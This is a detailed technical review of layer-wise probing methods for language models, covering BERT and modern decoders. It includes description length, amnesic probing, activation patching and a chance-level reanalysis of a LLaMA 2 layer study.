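At layer 0, eight of the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried were more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, and nothing at layer 0 shows which, but its random label never changes. The random labels still take many more bits to send, because the probe has to learn them one word at a time, and the description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten designs.

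Description length can also distinguish layers that accuracy can't. Layers 1 and 2 differ by 0.2 points of accuracy in the table, and their order changed with the random seed in repeated runs. The difference in description length was stable and favours layer 1, whereas selectivity favours layer 2 on the same model and task. The measures disagree because description length improves with anything that makes the labels easy to learn, including word identity, while selectivity subtracts whatever the probe could have achieved from word identity alone. Calling one layer "better" for parts of speech is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

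### Untrained models

Researchers can also compare a trained model with a copy whose layers have random weights. Even random layers mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and a probe can learn to use this mixture. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech with an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, almost as high as with ELMo's trained second layer.

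How much training contributes varies widely from task to task. On a second part-of-speech dataset, Voita and Titov needed 462 kilobits to encode the labels with the word vectors alone, 294 with a randomly initialised layer on top and 192 with the trained first layer. The random layer therefore accounts for 62% of the saving. For constituents, the figures are 1,149, 1,081 and 570, and the random layer accounts for only 12%. Accuracy rises clearly from layer 0 to layer 1 on both tasks, so the rise alone does not show how much training contributed.

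The description length was practically the same for both random layers on every task, so a difference between the trained layers comes from training. Training doesn't always shorten the description length, however. For coreference, another way of computing it gave 56.8 kilobits for the trained second layer and 54.3 for the random one. The random layers also sit on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, so these comparisons measure only what the layers above those vectors have learned, not the effect of training as a whole.

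### Can a later layer contain more information?

Pimentel and colleagues raise an objection that applies even to a perfectly controlled probe. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a label T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states R are known. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence S and nothing else. Processing can lose information about the label but can't create any, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

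I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

No layer can therefore contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences will practically never produce exactly the same vectors. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from any layer, so each layer contains as much information about the grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would get the same score at every layer, and that score would describe the language rather than the model.

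This is easiest to see for the hidden states of all tokens together. A single token's state can gain information from other tokens through attention, and in BERT it can draw on every word in the sentence within a single layer. Information moving between tokens therefore explains part of the rise just after layer 0, but it doesn't explain the later rises.

The argument also implies that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can train. Any real probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty, so the best one comes closest to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared them with the same kind of probe on fastText, a set of word vectors without context. For parts of speech, BERT gave the higher estimate in only five languages. In English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For grammatical dependencies, BERT gave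 the higher estimate in every language, by at most 12%.

### Usable information

A later layer can't extract information as well as a perfect probe could, because it has one attention step and one small feed-forward network with fixed weights. The form the information takes therefore affects whether that layer can use it. Pimentel and colleagues accept this point and recommend that future work measure how easily a probe can extract a property.

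Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide a definition. They choose a set V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes, and ask how well the best member of V can do:

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(y|x) that any predictor f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that are not given X. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information and the objection holds. If V is restricted, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text for anyone with unlimited computing power, but a human reader can use only the plain text.

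The same thing can happen inside a model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden state stores a whole number between 0 and 999 as a length along one direction. The state contains the number's parity, but odd and even numbers alternate along the direction, so no linear probe predicts parity appreciably better than guessing. H_V(Y) is 1 bit and H_V(Y|X) is also about 1 bit, so the usable information is close to zero. If the next layer writes +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, a linear probe can assign nearly all its probability to the right answer, and the usable information rises to almost 1 bit even though the total information has not changed.

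A rising curve therefore shows that the model's layers have put the property into a form that suits this kind of probe. This is a fact about the model, but a different probe family V could give a different curve. Linear probes are a reasonable choice for transformers because attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the normalised hidden state by a matrix. They only approximate what a layer can do, though, because attention also compares pairs of tokens and the MLP has a non-linear step.

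In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component whose access to information it measures. Their probe, a single attention unit, could extract most of a sentence's syntax tree from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. This makes it much more credible that the next layer could use the tree, but they describe it as an open question whether it does.

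### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed that question by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and measuring the damage. They cite earlier work in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require at all, so good readability alone could not settle the matter. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
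2. Remove the direction w that the classifier uses. If w has length 1, the new hidden state is h′ = h − (w · h)w. Now w · h′ is zero for every word, so this direction no longer distinguishes between them.
3. Train a new classifier on the new states, since other directions may still predict the property. Remove its direction too, and repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
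4. Pass the resulting states to the rest of BERT and count how many words it predicts correctly.
5. Go back to the original states, remove the same number of random directions, and count again.

The comparison with removing random directions is essential because any large change to the hidden states is likely to lower accuracy. If removing the property lowers accuracy more than removing random directions does, this is evidence that BERT uses the property. The change can be large when a property has many labels, because each round removes one direction per label. Grammatical dependencies have 41 labels, so 18 rounds removed 738 of the 768 available directions.

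Phrase boundaries were the clearest case of information that a probe can read but BERT does not use. A probe on the final hidden states could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for always giving the most common answer. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Coarse part-of-speech labels were also easy to read, but removing that information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random removal left it at 89.7%. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word prediction suffered after removal, although six is a small sample.

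*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the experiment and found that the original removal method is too destructive. It compared that method with two gentler ones that need to remove only one direction per label. Mean projection removes the direction between the average state of the words with a given label and the average state of the rest. LEACE is mathematically proven to remove all linear information about the property. Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy after the property is removed, then its accuracy after random removal. The intact model scored 94.1.

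| Property removed | Original method, 2020 | Original method, 2025 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 7.1 / 12.3 | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 12.3 / 56.5 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 61.9 / 89.7 | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

When the experiment was repeated with the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so it no longer showed that BERT used those two. The gentler methods show that BERT uses all three, but the effects are much smaller. Removing coarse parts of speech causes a drop of 4 to 7 points, compared with 32 in the original study. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical information is now stronger, but the original figures greatly overstate how much BERT depends on it.

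### Where BERT uses a property

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at each layer of BERT-base in turn and let the remaining layers run as usual. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, as in the edge-probing experiments, coarse parts of speech mattered most at layer 11, where removing them lowered prediction accuracy by 41 points more than random removal did. This contradicts a natural reading of the order Tenney and colleagues found, that parts of speech belong to the early layers. A probe could read parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, so they were readable long before the layer where removing them did the most damage. Entities also mattered most at layer 11, where removing them lowered accuracy by 31 points. This agrees better with the earlier study, whose mixing weights for entities were slightly greater in the higher layers.

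The results changed when the word was masked, as it usually is in BERT's training. Parts of speech now mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. In this setting, a probe could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, well after layer 3. The layer where a property matters can come before or after the layer where it is easiest to read, depending on the task.

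These locations are approximate, because later layers can rebuild what the experimenter has removed. With the word visible, removing part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers lowered later probe scores by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points in the second half of the network. The peak at layer 11 may therefore partly reflect how few layers remained to rebuild the information. The layer experiments also used the original, more destructive removal method, so they need repeating with a gentler one.

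### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a hidden state instead of removing something from it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and saves the hidden states from the first. She then reruns the second prompt, but inserts a saved state at one layer and one token. If the model now predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the inserted state caused the change.

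A common measure uses the gap d between the model's score for "Paris" and its score for "Rome":

effect = (d_patched − d_Italy) / (d_France − d_Italy)

If d is 6 for the France prompt, −5 for the Italy prompt and 3.8 after the patch, the effect is (3.8 + 5) / (6 + 5) = 0.8. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it carried over the whole difference. Repeating the test at every layer and token shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer.

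The inserted state comes from a real run, so the model is less likely to receive vectors unlike those it normally produces. But the patch transfers everything that differs between the two prompts at that point. Right after the embedding, replacing the vector for "Italy" is the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the effect will be 1 even though no layer has yet retrieved a capital. A patch with no effect is also ambiguous, because the model may be able to compute the same answer another way.

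A researcher can make the method more specific by replacing only the part of the state that lies along a probe's direction. In the invented six-layer model that decided whether a number was odd or even, a probe found the answer along one direction by layer 3. Replacing an even number's value along that direction with an odd number's would test whether layers 4 to 6 use it. If the output changed from "even" to "odd", they do. If it stayed the same, they probably recompute the answer from the digits.

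### What each result supports

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy on held-out texts | The hidden states allow this probe to predict the labels | Memorised words, correlated properties, use by the model |
| High selectivity | Memorising words does not explain the score | Correlated properties, use by the model |
| Shorter description length at one layer | The labels are easier to learn from that layer | Whether word identity is the reason |
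| Higher score than an untrained copy | Training made the property more readable | Use by the model |
| More damage from removing the property than from random removal | The model relies on the removed directions | Whether they carry other information too |
| Patching changes the output | The replaced state affects this answer | Which information in it does so |
| Low probe score | This probe could not learn the property from this data | Whether the information is there |

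When a linear probe scores no better than chance, the model's later layers might still be able to decode the information, because they are more capable than the probe. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a highly non-linear encoding can hold a lot of total information but very little that a restricted predictor can use. Elazar and colleagues claim that a model cannot use information on which a probe scores no better than chance, which would hold if the probe were at least as capable as the layers that follow.

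A probe can also fail for lack of training data. For Tamil parts of speech, Pimentel and colleagues had only 6,329 training words, and their probe found 0.11 bits less information in BERT's states than in the simple word vectors. If, as they argue, BERT's states contain at least as much information, the shortfall must come from the probe. A stronger probe and more data make a negative result more convincing, but they can't prove that the information is absent. The model's structure sometimes can. For example, a decoder's state at "bank" can't draw on a later word that settles its meaning.

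## Do modern language models keep BERT's order of linguistic features?

Most of the evidence about linguistic features across layers comes from BERT and its close relatives. *Holmes*, a 2024 benchmark by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 probing studies that appeared up to August 2023. These studies tested BERT on 72% of their tasks but almost entirely left out newer decoders such as LLaMA 2. Even part-of-speech labelling, the most popular task, was tested on only 23% of the models.

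The order that Tenney and colleagues reported, from parts of speech through syntax and semantic roles to coreference, was therefore a result about encoders. Decoders differ from BERT in attention direction, training objective, training data and usually size, and any of these differences could change the order. The most direct test is a study by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, but its preprint and published version differ in scope.

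### One study, two versions

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models, from BERT-base to decoders such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The published paper, presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, covers two properties of a single word: which word it is and how it is inflected.

An earlier version, the preprint *Echoes of BERT* of October 2025, covered eight linguistic tasks. It reported that early layers capture syntax, such as parts of speech and dependencies, middle layers handle semantic roles and entities, and late layers encode discourse, a category that here includes coreference and relations. It found this order in BERT and also in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, an openly documented family of decoders.

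The claim that modern models keep BERT's order therefore comes from the preprint. The published paper's results neither confirm nor contradict it, because a probe can often predict both word identity and inflection from the word alone, without the kind of context that separates early stages of the old pipeline from late ones.

The preprint's three zones are also more clear-cut than the original BERT results, in which relations had no clear location and the two measures disagreed about entities. Slobodkin and colleagues found that context length was a confound in BERT, and it could also explain why coreference appears in late layers in newer models.

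### Word identity and inflection

The published study covers six languages, including German, Russian and Turkish. For the word "walked", the word-identity label is the lemma, or dictionary form, "walk", and the inflection label is the past tense. At each layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a two-layer neural network. The linear probe uses ridge regression, which finds the weight matrix W that minimises

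Σ ‖y − W h(ℓ)‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here y is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the correct label. The second term keeps the weights small. The probe predicts the label with the highest output. Unlike logistic regression, ridge regression has an exact solution that can be calculated directly, which is convenient when there are thousands of lemmas. Li and Subramani also trained probes on arbitrary control labels to measure selectivity.

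| Measure | Inflection | Word identity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, early layers | about 0.9–1.0 | about 0.8–1.0 |
| Linear probe, later layers | about 0.9–1.0 | lower, and falling with depth |
| Selectivity | 0.4–0.6 in most languages | near zero |
| Two-layer probe minus linear probe | slightly negative to near zero in Qwen2.5 | −0.2 to −0.5, with the largest gaps in early layers |

Inflection has no meaningful peak layer, because its probe scores are close to the maximum and barely change with depth. Its selectivity implies that the probes scored only about 0.3 to 0.6 on the control labels, so memorising arbitrary labels can't explain the whole result. But the high score at the start suggests that much of the information is already in the word's embedding. An English probe could learn that words ending in "-ed" are usually in the past tense, and the residual stream could carry that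 information upwards without any layer computing it.

The layers would matter more for a form such as "put", which can be present or past. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they did not examine such ambiguous forms separately. As with parts of speech in BERT, a high average could hide a minority of forms that depend on context and become readable only in much later layers.

Li and Subramani describe word identity as becoming progressively non-linear with depth, but the probe results don't show that this is the main reason it becomes harder to read. If it were, the two-layer probe should overtake the linear one in deep layers, but the linear probe did better for every model family and language. A sufficiently wide two-layer network can imitate a linear probe, so its lower score probably reflects the difficulty of training it on thousands of lemmas, many of them rare. The gap between the probes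 narrows with depth, but it would do so anyway as the linear score falls. The published abstract makes the safer claim that word identity "increasingly weakens with depth".

### Are early layers lexical?

Selectivity was near zero, meaning that the probes learned arbitrary labels about as well as real lemmas. Their high scores for word identity near the bottom of a model are therefore no evidence that the early layers organise words by lemma. This also weakens the case that these layers specialise in vocabulary.

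Suppose an early layer gave "walk", "walks" and "walked" similar hidden states because they are forms of the same verb. A probe trained on the first two could then predict the lemma of the third. The similarity would not help it predict random labels that put each form in a different class, so the real task would be easier and selectivity would be positive. If the layer only kept the three words distinguishable, the probe would have to learn each one separately in both tasks, and selectivity would be close to zero.

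Every hidden state starts as the token's own embedding, so we would expect high scores in early layers even if those layers left the embedding unchanged.

However, near-zero selectivity does not show that the information is absent. A probe learns lemmas largely by memorising a label for each word, so subtracting the control score leaves little by design. Li and Subramani note that the result is perhaps unsurprising with so many rare classes, but they also conclude that models store lexical relationships through memorisation. The control labels can't support that conclusion, because they test what the probe memorises, not how the model stores words.

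In their comparison, word identity in the middle layers was much harder to read from the output of the attention heads than from the residual stream. This fits a simpler account, in which the word's original vector stays in the stream while attention adds information about other words. In checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, another family of open decoders, the readability of word identity peaked early in training and then slowly declined, while that of inflection stayed stable. A layer's score may therefore depend on how long the model has been trained.

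A high probe score is also weak evidence that a property is prominent within a layer. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation between hidden states, while in Llama-3.1-8B it takes 2,051 of the 4,096 directions to reach 90%. A linear probe can read inflection in both models because it can use a direction that contributes almost nothing to the total variation.

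Li and Subramani tried to change such information by adding vectors to the hidden states that should alter a word's inflection. The probe's predictions shifted by 0.9 to 1.0 on average, but the effect dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 in some layers of the Qwen2.5 models. They measured only the probe's response, not whether the model would go on to write a different word.

### The valley in the middle

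Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a less regular curve for word identity. They studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce embeddings of whole texts. Their linear probe converts each hidden state into a vector and identifies the input token by comparing that vector with the rows of the model's embedding table. Tokens were easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

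This recovery doesn't necessarily conflict with the steady decline that Li and Subramani reported. Their probe had to give the lemma "walk" for "walked", while this one had to identify the exact token. The models and scoring also differed. But the recovery makes it hard to describe successive layers as gradually replacing words with meanings.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested how far shared wording distorts similarity between sentences. They took a sentence a, a paraphrase p and a distractor d that reuses most of the words of a but means something else. A layer succeeds if

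distance(a, p) < min[distance(a, d), distance(p, d)]

so the two sentences with the same meaning must be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances were in random order, a layer would succeed a third of the time.

An invented example uses the sentence "the dog chased the cat", its paraphrase "the cat was pursued by the dog" and the distractor "the cat chased the dog". In a decoder that adds no position information to its embeddings, averaging the token vectors at layer 0 gives the same result for the original and the distractor, so the distance between them is zero and the test must fail. Later layers can succeed only if attention has made the vectors reflect who chased whom.

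The results depended on how the researchers reduced each layer to a single vector. Averaging over all tokens often gave a curve that dipped in the middle layers and then recovered, while using the last token's vector gave one that stagnated or rose slowly over the same layers. The choice of method can therefore create or remove a mid-depth dip in the same model. On CounterFact, a dataset in which the distractors mostly change a name or other entity, averaging worked consistently better than using the last token.

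The layers with the most failures on these tests were also those where the token probe did worst, so shared words seem to affect similarity most where words are hardest to identify. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model is re-encoding its input in these layers. The two measurements also use the hidden states differently. A distance depends on all directions and is dominated by those with the most variation, while a probe can select the few that identify a token. A layer can therefore score as strongly lexical by the distance test and weakly lexical by the probe.

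On a collection of standard tests for text embeddings, performance in classification, retrieval and sentence similarity improved at first, fell at around 40 to 60% of the depth and recovered near the top. Information about meaning therefore did not simply increase as information about word identity weakened. The best layer was usually among the last few, though often not the last one. Reranking scores, which measure how well a model orders a list of candidate texts, stayed nearly constant, and clustering generally improved with depth.

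These results are compatible with the preprint's claim that middle layers handle semantics. The preprint's semantic tasks concern the role or type of a phrase, whereas the embedding tests mostly concern the content of a whole text. A layer could identify "the dog" as the one doing the chasing and still represent a paragraph's overall content poorly. But "semantic information peaks in the middle" is too broad a description of either set of results.

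### Semantic roles in small decoders

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked more closely at one step of BERT's order, identifying who did what to whom. They trained four decoders from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each model then received a question such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence, and had to mark the words in the sentence that answered the question.

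The experiment had three conditions. In the random baseline, the transformer layers kept their initial random weights. In the frozen condition, the layers kept the weights they had learned from predicting text throughout the role task. In full fine-tuning, the whole model trained on the role task. The scores are F1, which here measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct answer.

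| Transformer parameters | Layers | Random baseline | Frozen | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 4 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 6 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 8 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Learning to predict text added between 12 and 19 points over random layers. Griffiths and Musolesi express this as a share of the total gain:

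E = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

For the largest model, E = (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1) = 0.47, compared with 0.60 for the smallest. E falls even though the frozen scores rise, because the scores with full fine-tuning rise faster. A lower E therefore doesn't mean that the larger model encodes less information about roles.

In the "frozen" condition, the token embeddings could still change during the role task. The models had never seen the marker between question and sentence used as a separator, and Griffiths and Musolesi wanted them to be able to adapt to it. They point out that a token's embedding is identical in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so the embeddings alone cannot be used to tell who bit whom. The random baseline also had trainable embeddings. But pre-trained layers may make better use of adapted embeddings than random layers can. If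 so, the gap of 12 to 19 points overstates how much role information was readable before the embeddings were adapted.

To remove this effect, they trained separate probes on each layer of the untouched models. These probes scored between 10 and 26 F1. They had only 500 training examples, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but the scores are a more cautious estimate of what prediction training alone makes readable.

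Griffiths and Musolesi also found that hidden states for different roles formed more distinct clusters in deeper layers. This is compatible with roles becoming readable fairly late, as they did in BERT. But it doesn't establish an order, because the study includes no syntactic task and its deepest model has only eight layers. In interventions on individual neurons, those that responded to agents (the ones performing an action) helped small models identify agents but interfered in large ones, while neurons for time expressions helped at every size.

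### Why BERT's depths don't carry over

In "Mary pushed John", a decoder's state at "Mary" can't draw on the verb because the verb comes later. Information about Mary's role therefore has to appear at a later token, and a probe that reads only "Mary" would miss it. Griffiths and Musolesi largely avoid this problem by putting the question first, so the action it is about is already in the context when the model reaches the name.

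One-sided context can also distort the expected layer, an average that Tenney and colleagues calculated. This average leaves out examples that are not predictable at any depth. A decoder may never resolve some examples that depend on later words, so its average would exclude them but BERT's would not. The two averages would then cover different examples, even on the same dataset.

The choice of token matters for single words as well. Models often split a word into several pieces, and in a decoder only the last piece's representation can contain information from the whole word. Li and Subramani therefore used the last piece, though they acknowledge that this may not be best for every model. For a whole sentence, the last token has the most context, but it is also the position from which the decoder must predict the next token.

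This particularly affects the final layers. BERT's output at a given position predicts the word at that position. A decoder's output at "walked" predicts the next word, perhaps "home", so keeping details about "walked" readable in its last layers helps less with the prediction. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the late drop in token identity to the growing influence of the training objective. Layers at a relative depth of 0.95 can therefore do different work in BERT and LLaMA, regardless of any shift in depth with model size.

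Waldis and colleagues used the Holmes benchmark to test 59 models on 208 English datasets covering word structure, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Decoders scored lower than encoders, and even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than encoders with 110 million. But Holmes probes only the last layer, so the results can't show the order of features across depth. They also can't show whether a decoder never had the information about a word, or had it in its middle layers and lost some of it while preparing the next prediction.

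Differences between tasks and label sets add to the problem. The edge probes on BERT were given the correct phrase and only had to classify its role, whereas Griffiths and Musolesi required the model to find the phrase that answered a question. Both test semantic roles, but the information they need could become readable at different layers even in the same model.

Among these studies, only the October 2025 preprint reports the order of several higher-level tasks in both BERT and modern decoders. A stricter comparison would use identical labels, match the distances between words and include only examples where the necessary context comes before the token that the probe reads. It would also report how much of each curve comes from the word itself, since that part can be high at every layer without showing where the model processes the sentence.

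## What did the LLaMA 2 study find, and do its numbers support it?

In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended the layer-by-layer approach from linguistic features to what they call high-order tasks: calculation, mathematical word problems, logical reasoning, truthfulness and factual knowledge. They tested LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively. The revised text of January 2024, headed *Beyond Surface*, gives layer-by-layer scores for five test sets, so readers can check its conclusions against them.

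The LLaMA 2 study's central conclusion is that the model has arithmetic and facts mainly in its upper layers, but some reasoning ability in every layer, even the first. Reasoning ability in the first layer would be surprising, because in BERT a classifier matching a verb to its subject, with one misleading noun between them, did best at layer 8, and recognising a valid solution to a word problem is presumably harder.

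### The tasks and their wrong options

Every task is multiple choice. Chen and colleagues chose this format partly because the lower layers of LLaMA 2 tend to repeat words when generating text, which would put them at an unfair disadvantage if the study compared free-form answers.

| Test set | What it tests | Questions | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Sums with whole or decimal numbers | 3,600 of each kind | 4 |
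| MPS-Cal | Word problems, wrong options with a calculation error | 712 | 3 |
| MPS-Rea | Word problems, wrong options with a reasoning error | 1,000 | 4.9 |
| ReClor | Logical reasoning | 500 | 4 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers to questions that invite false ones | 817 | 7.6 |
| LAMA (a subset) | Facts, as sentences with a missing term | 3,070 | 9.7 |

A program generated the arithmetic expressions and made three wrong answers for each by shifting the correct answer up or down by a random amount of at most 20. For 2331 + 2693, the options are 5024 (correct), 5018, 5005 and 5025. The expressions range from one operation on one- or two-digit numbers to three operations on numbers with up to six digits.

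The two math problem solving (MPS) sets come from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 13B on GSM8K, sampled 100 solutions per problem, and sorted the failures. If recalculating the formulas would have given the right answer, the solution became a wrong option in MPS-Cal. If every calculation was right but the conclusion was wrong, it went into MPS-Rea. One MPS-Cal question asks how many juice boxes three children need for 25 weeks of five school days. All three options multiply the same numbers, but the correct one gets 375 and the wrong ones get 75 and 105.

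ReClor takes its questions from graduate admission tests, each with a short passage and four answer options. The LAMA questions look like "kerosene is a subclass of ___", where the answer is petroleum.

### How each layer got a score

Chen and colleagues call these probing tasks, but they train no probe. They use option scoring. The model receives four or six solved examples of the task, depending on the set, then the question, and the option it considers most likely counts as its answer. For an option o made up of tokens o₁ to oₙ,

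log P(o | q) = Σ log p(oᵢ | q, o₁ … oᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to n

The model scores each option without the other options in its input. The published formula does not divide by the token count n, so every extra token lowers an option's score.

This defines an answer for the whole model, but not for a single layer such as layer 12, and the paper doesn't spell out how it gets one. For its scoring, it cites *DoLa* (2023), a method by Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues that applies the model's output head to the hidden states of intermediate layers. Since Chen and colleagues trained nothing, they most likely did the same, which would make their layer scores output-head readouts.

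*DoLa*, by Chuang and colleagues, uses the readout for a different purpose. It aims to make a model more truthful by comparing the next-word scores of a late layer with those of an earlier one and favouring words whose scores rose in between. When releasing the code, Chuang claimed an improvement of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA for models of the first LLaMA family. The later implementation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, picks the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones and subtracts its scores. Whether the early readout reflects everything the layer contains doesn't matter for this purpose, but it matters a great deal for mapping where knowledge lies in the network.

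### What Chen and colleagues concluded

Chen and colleagues found almost no ability to calculate with five- and six-digit numbers in the lower layers of any model. This ability then rose steeply with depth and peaked in the last few layers. LAMA scores also started low and were highest at the last layer, but scores on MPS-Rea, TruthfulQA and ReClor changed comparatively little with depth. Chen and colleagues took this to mean that "abstract thinking" is present throughout, while the upper layers add computation and knowledge of the world. They also found that the lower layers of the three models behaved almost identically.

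Chen and colleagues found that larger LLaMA 2 models reason better and give more truthful answers, but hardly know more facts or calculate better. LAMA scores were 57.9, 57.9 and 58.7 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models. On MPS-Cal, the 70B model scored 48.3, compared with 30.2 for the 13B and 28.7 for the 7B. Since all three scored about the same on plain arithmetic, the researchers attributed the difference to better reasoning.

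The researchers acknowledge some of the study's limits. They say the results need not match what LLaMA 2 can do when it generates text, and that they can't explain why several scores peak two to seven layers before the end.

### The scores against chance

The paper discusses its curves without mentioning chance levels, but its description of the test sets is enough to calculate them. With four options, guessing scores 25% on average. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves a guesser's score, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance level and n is the number of questions. For ReClor's 500 questions, it is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 percentage points.

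Random guessing on TruthfulQA would be right about one time in five. Each question has 7.6 answers on average, 3.5 true and 4.1 false, and the version used for the layer scores offers only one of the true answers alongside the false ones.

| Test set | Chance | Standard error | Layer 1 (7B / 13B / 70B) | Last layer (7B / 13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 10% | 0.5 | 3.8 / 5.0 / 5.0 | 57.9 / 57.9 / 58.7 |
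| ReClor | 25% | 1.9 | 14.4 / 14.8 / 15.0 | 20.0 / 23.7 / 26.4 |
| TruthfulQA | about 20% | 1.4 | 20.3 / 22.3 / 20.7 | 28.6 / 29.1 / 37.3 |
| MPS-Cal | 33% | 1.8 | 8.4 / 8.6 / 8.0 | 28.7 / 30.2 / 48.3 |
| MPS-Rea | at least 20% | 1.3 | 44.8 / 44.9 / 44.7 | 47.0 / 46.6 / 51.9 |

On ReClor, all three models start about ten points below chance, which is 25%. The 7B model never reaches chance, and its best score is 21.4% at layer 26. The 70B model first reaches 25% at layer 48, peaks at 29.0% at layer 76 and ends at 26.4%. That peak is two standard errors above chance, which would be weak evidence if only one layer had been tested and is weaker because it is the best of 80. The ReClor results therefore provide no evidence of reasoning in the lower layers and very little evidence of it in the top layers.

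On TruthfulQA, the first layer scores at about chance. The last layers score above chance, clearly so in the 70B model. This is evidence of truthfulness in the upper layers, but the paper lists it among the abilities present from the lowest layers.

The MPS-Cal results are the strangest. The first layers score about 8%, against 33% for guessing. The 7B and 13B models stay below chance at every layer, with best scores of 30.3% and 31.2%. The 70B model passes chance at layer 68 and reaches 50.1% at layer 78.

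By about layer 12, the 7B model scores around 20% on LAMA, twice the chance level, yet Chen and colleagues describe the lower layers as having almost no factual knowledge. The same layers score around 15% on ReClor, well below chance, and they take this as a sign of reasoning ability. Relative to chance, the lower layers of LLaMA 2 show some evidence of factual knowledge and none of logical reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of the published claim.

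### Why a layer can do worse than guessing

A model with no information about a question would score at chance, which is about 33% with three options. A readout that scores 8% must systematically select wrong answers, so something about the options must distinguish the wrong ones from the right one.

Option length is a plausible explanation. Suppose an early layer's readout gives each of LLaMA 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability. Each token in an option then adds log(1/32,000), or about −10.4, to that option's score. An option of 20 tokens scores about −207 and one of 25 tokens about −259, so the shortest option always scores highest, regardless of content.

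In the juice-box question, the correct option begins "Peyton needs 25 weeks", and one of the wrong options is the same calculation without "Peyton needs". A readout containing no information about English or arithmetic would therefore select a wrong answer here. If correct options in MPS-Cal tend to be slightly more complete than at least one of the wrong options, scores would fall far below 33%. The same could happen on ReClor, because test writers often have to qualify the correct option more carefully than the others.

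The readout's probabilities may be even closer to equal than this suggests. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* reports that in Llama and similar models the variance of the layers' output grows exponentially with depth, so early hidden states are small compared with late ones. The final normalisation would rescale them, but the DoLa implementation on Hugging Face applies the output matrix to intermediate states without any normalisation. If Chen and colleagues did this too, small states would produce small differences between token scores, which softmax would turn into nearly equal probabilities.

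This remains a hypothesis, since the paper does not report the lengths of its options. Other features could have a similar effect. For example, early readouts often predict the token they have just seen, which would favour options with repeated words or digits. Dividing each option's score by its number of tokens would test for length. Scoring the options without the question would be a broader test. If the layer 1 results stayed the same, they could not depend on solving the problem.

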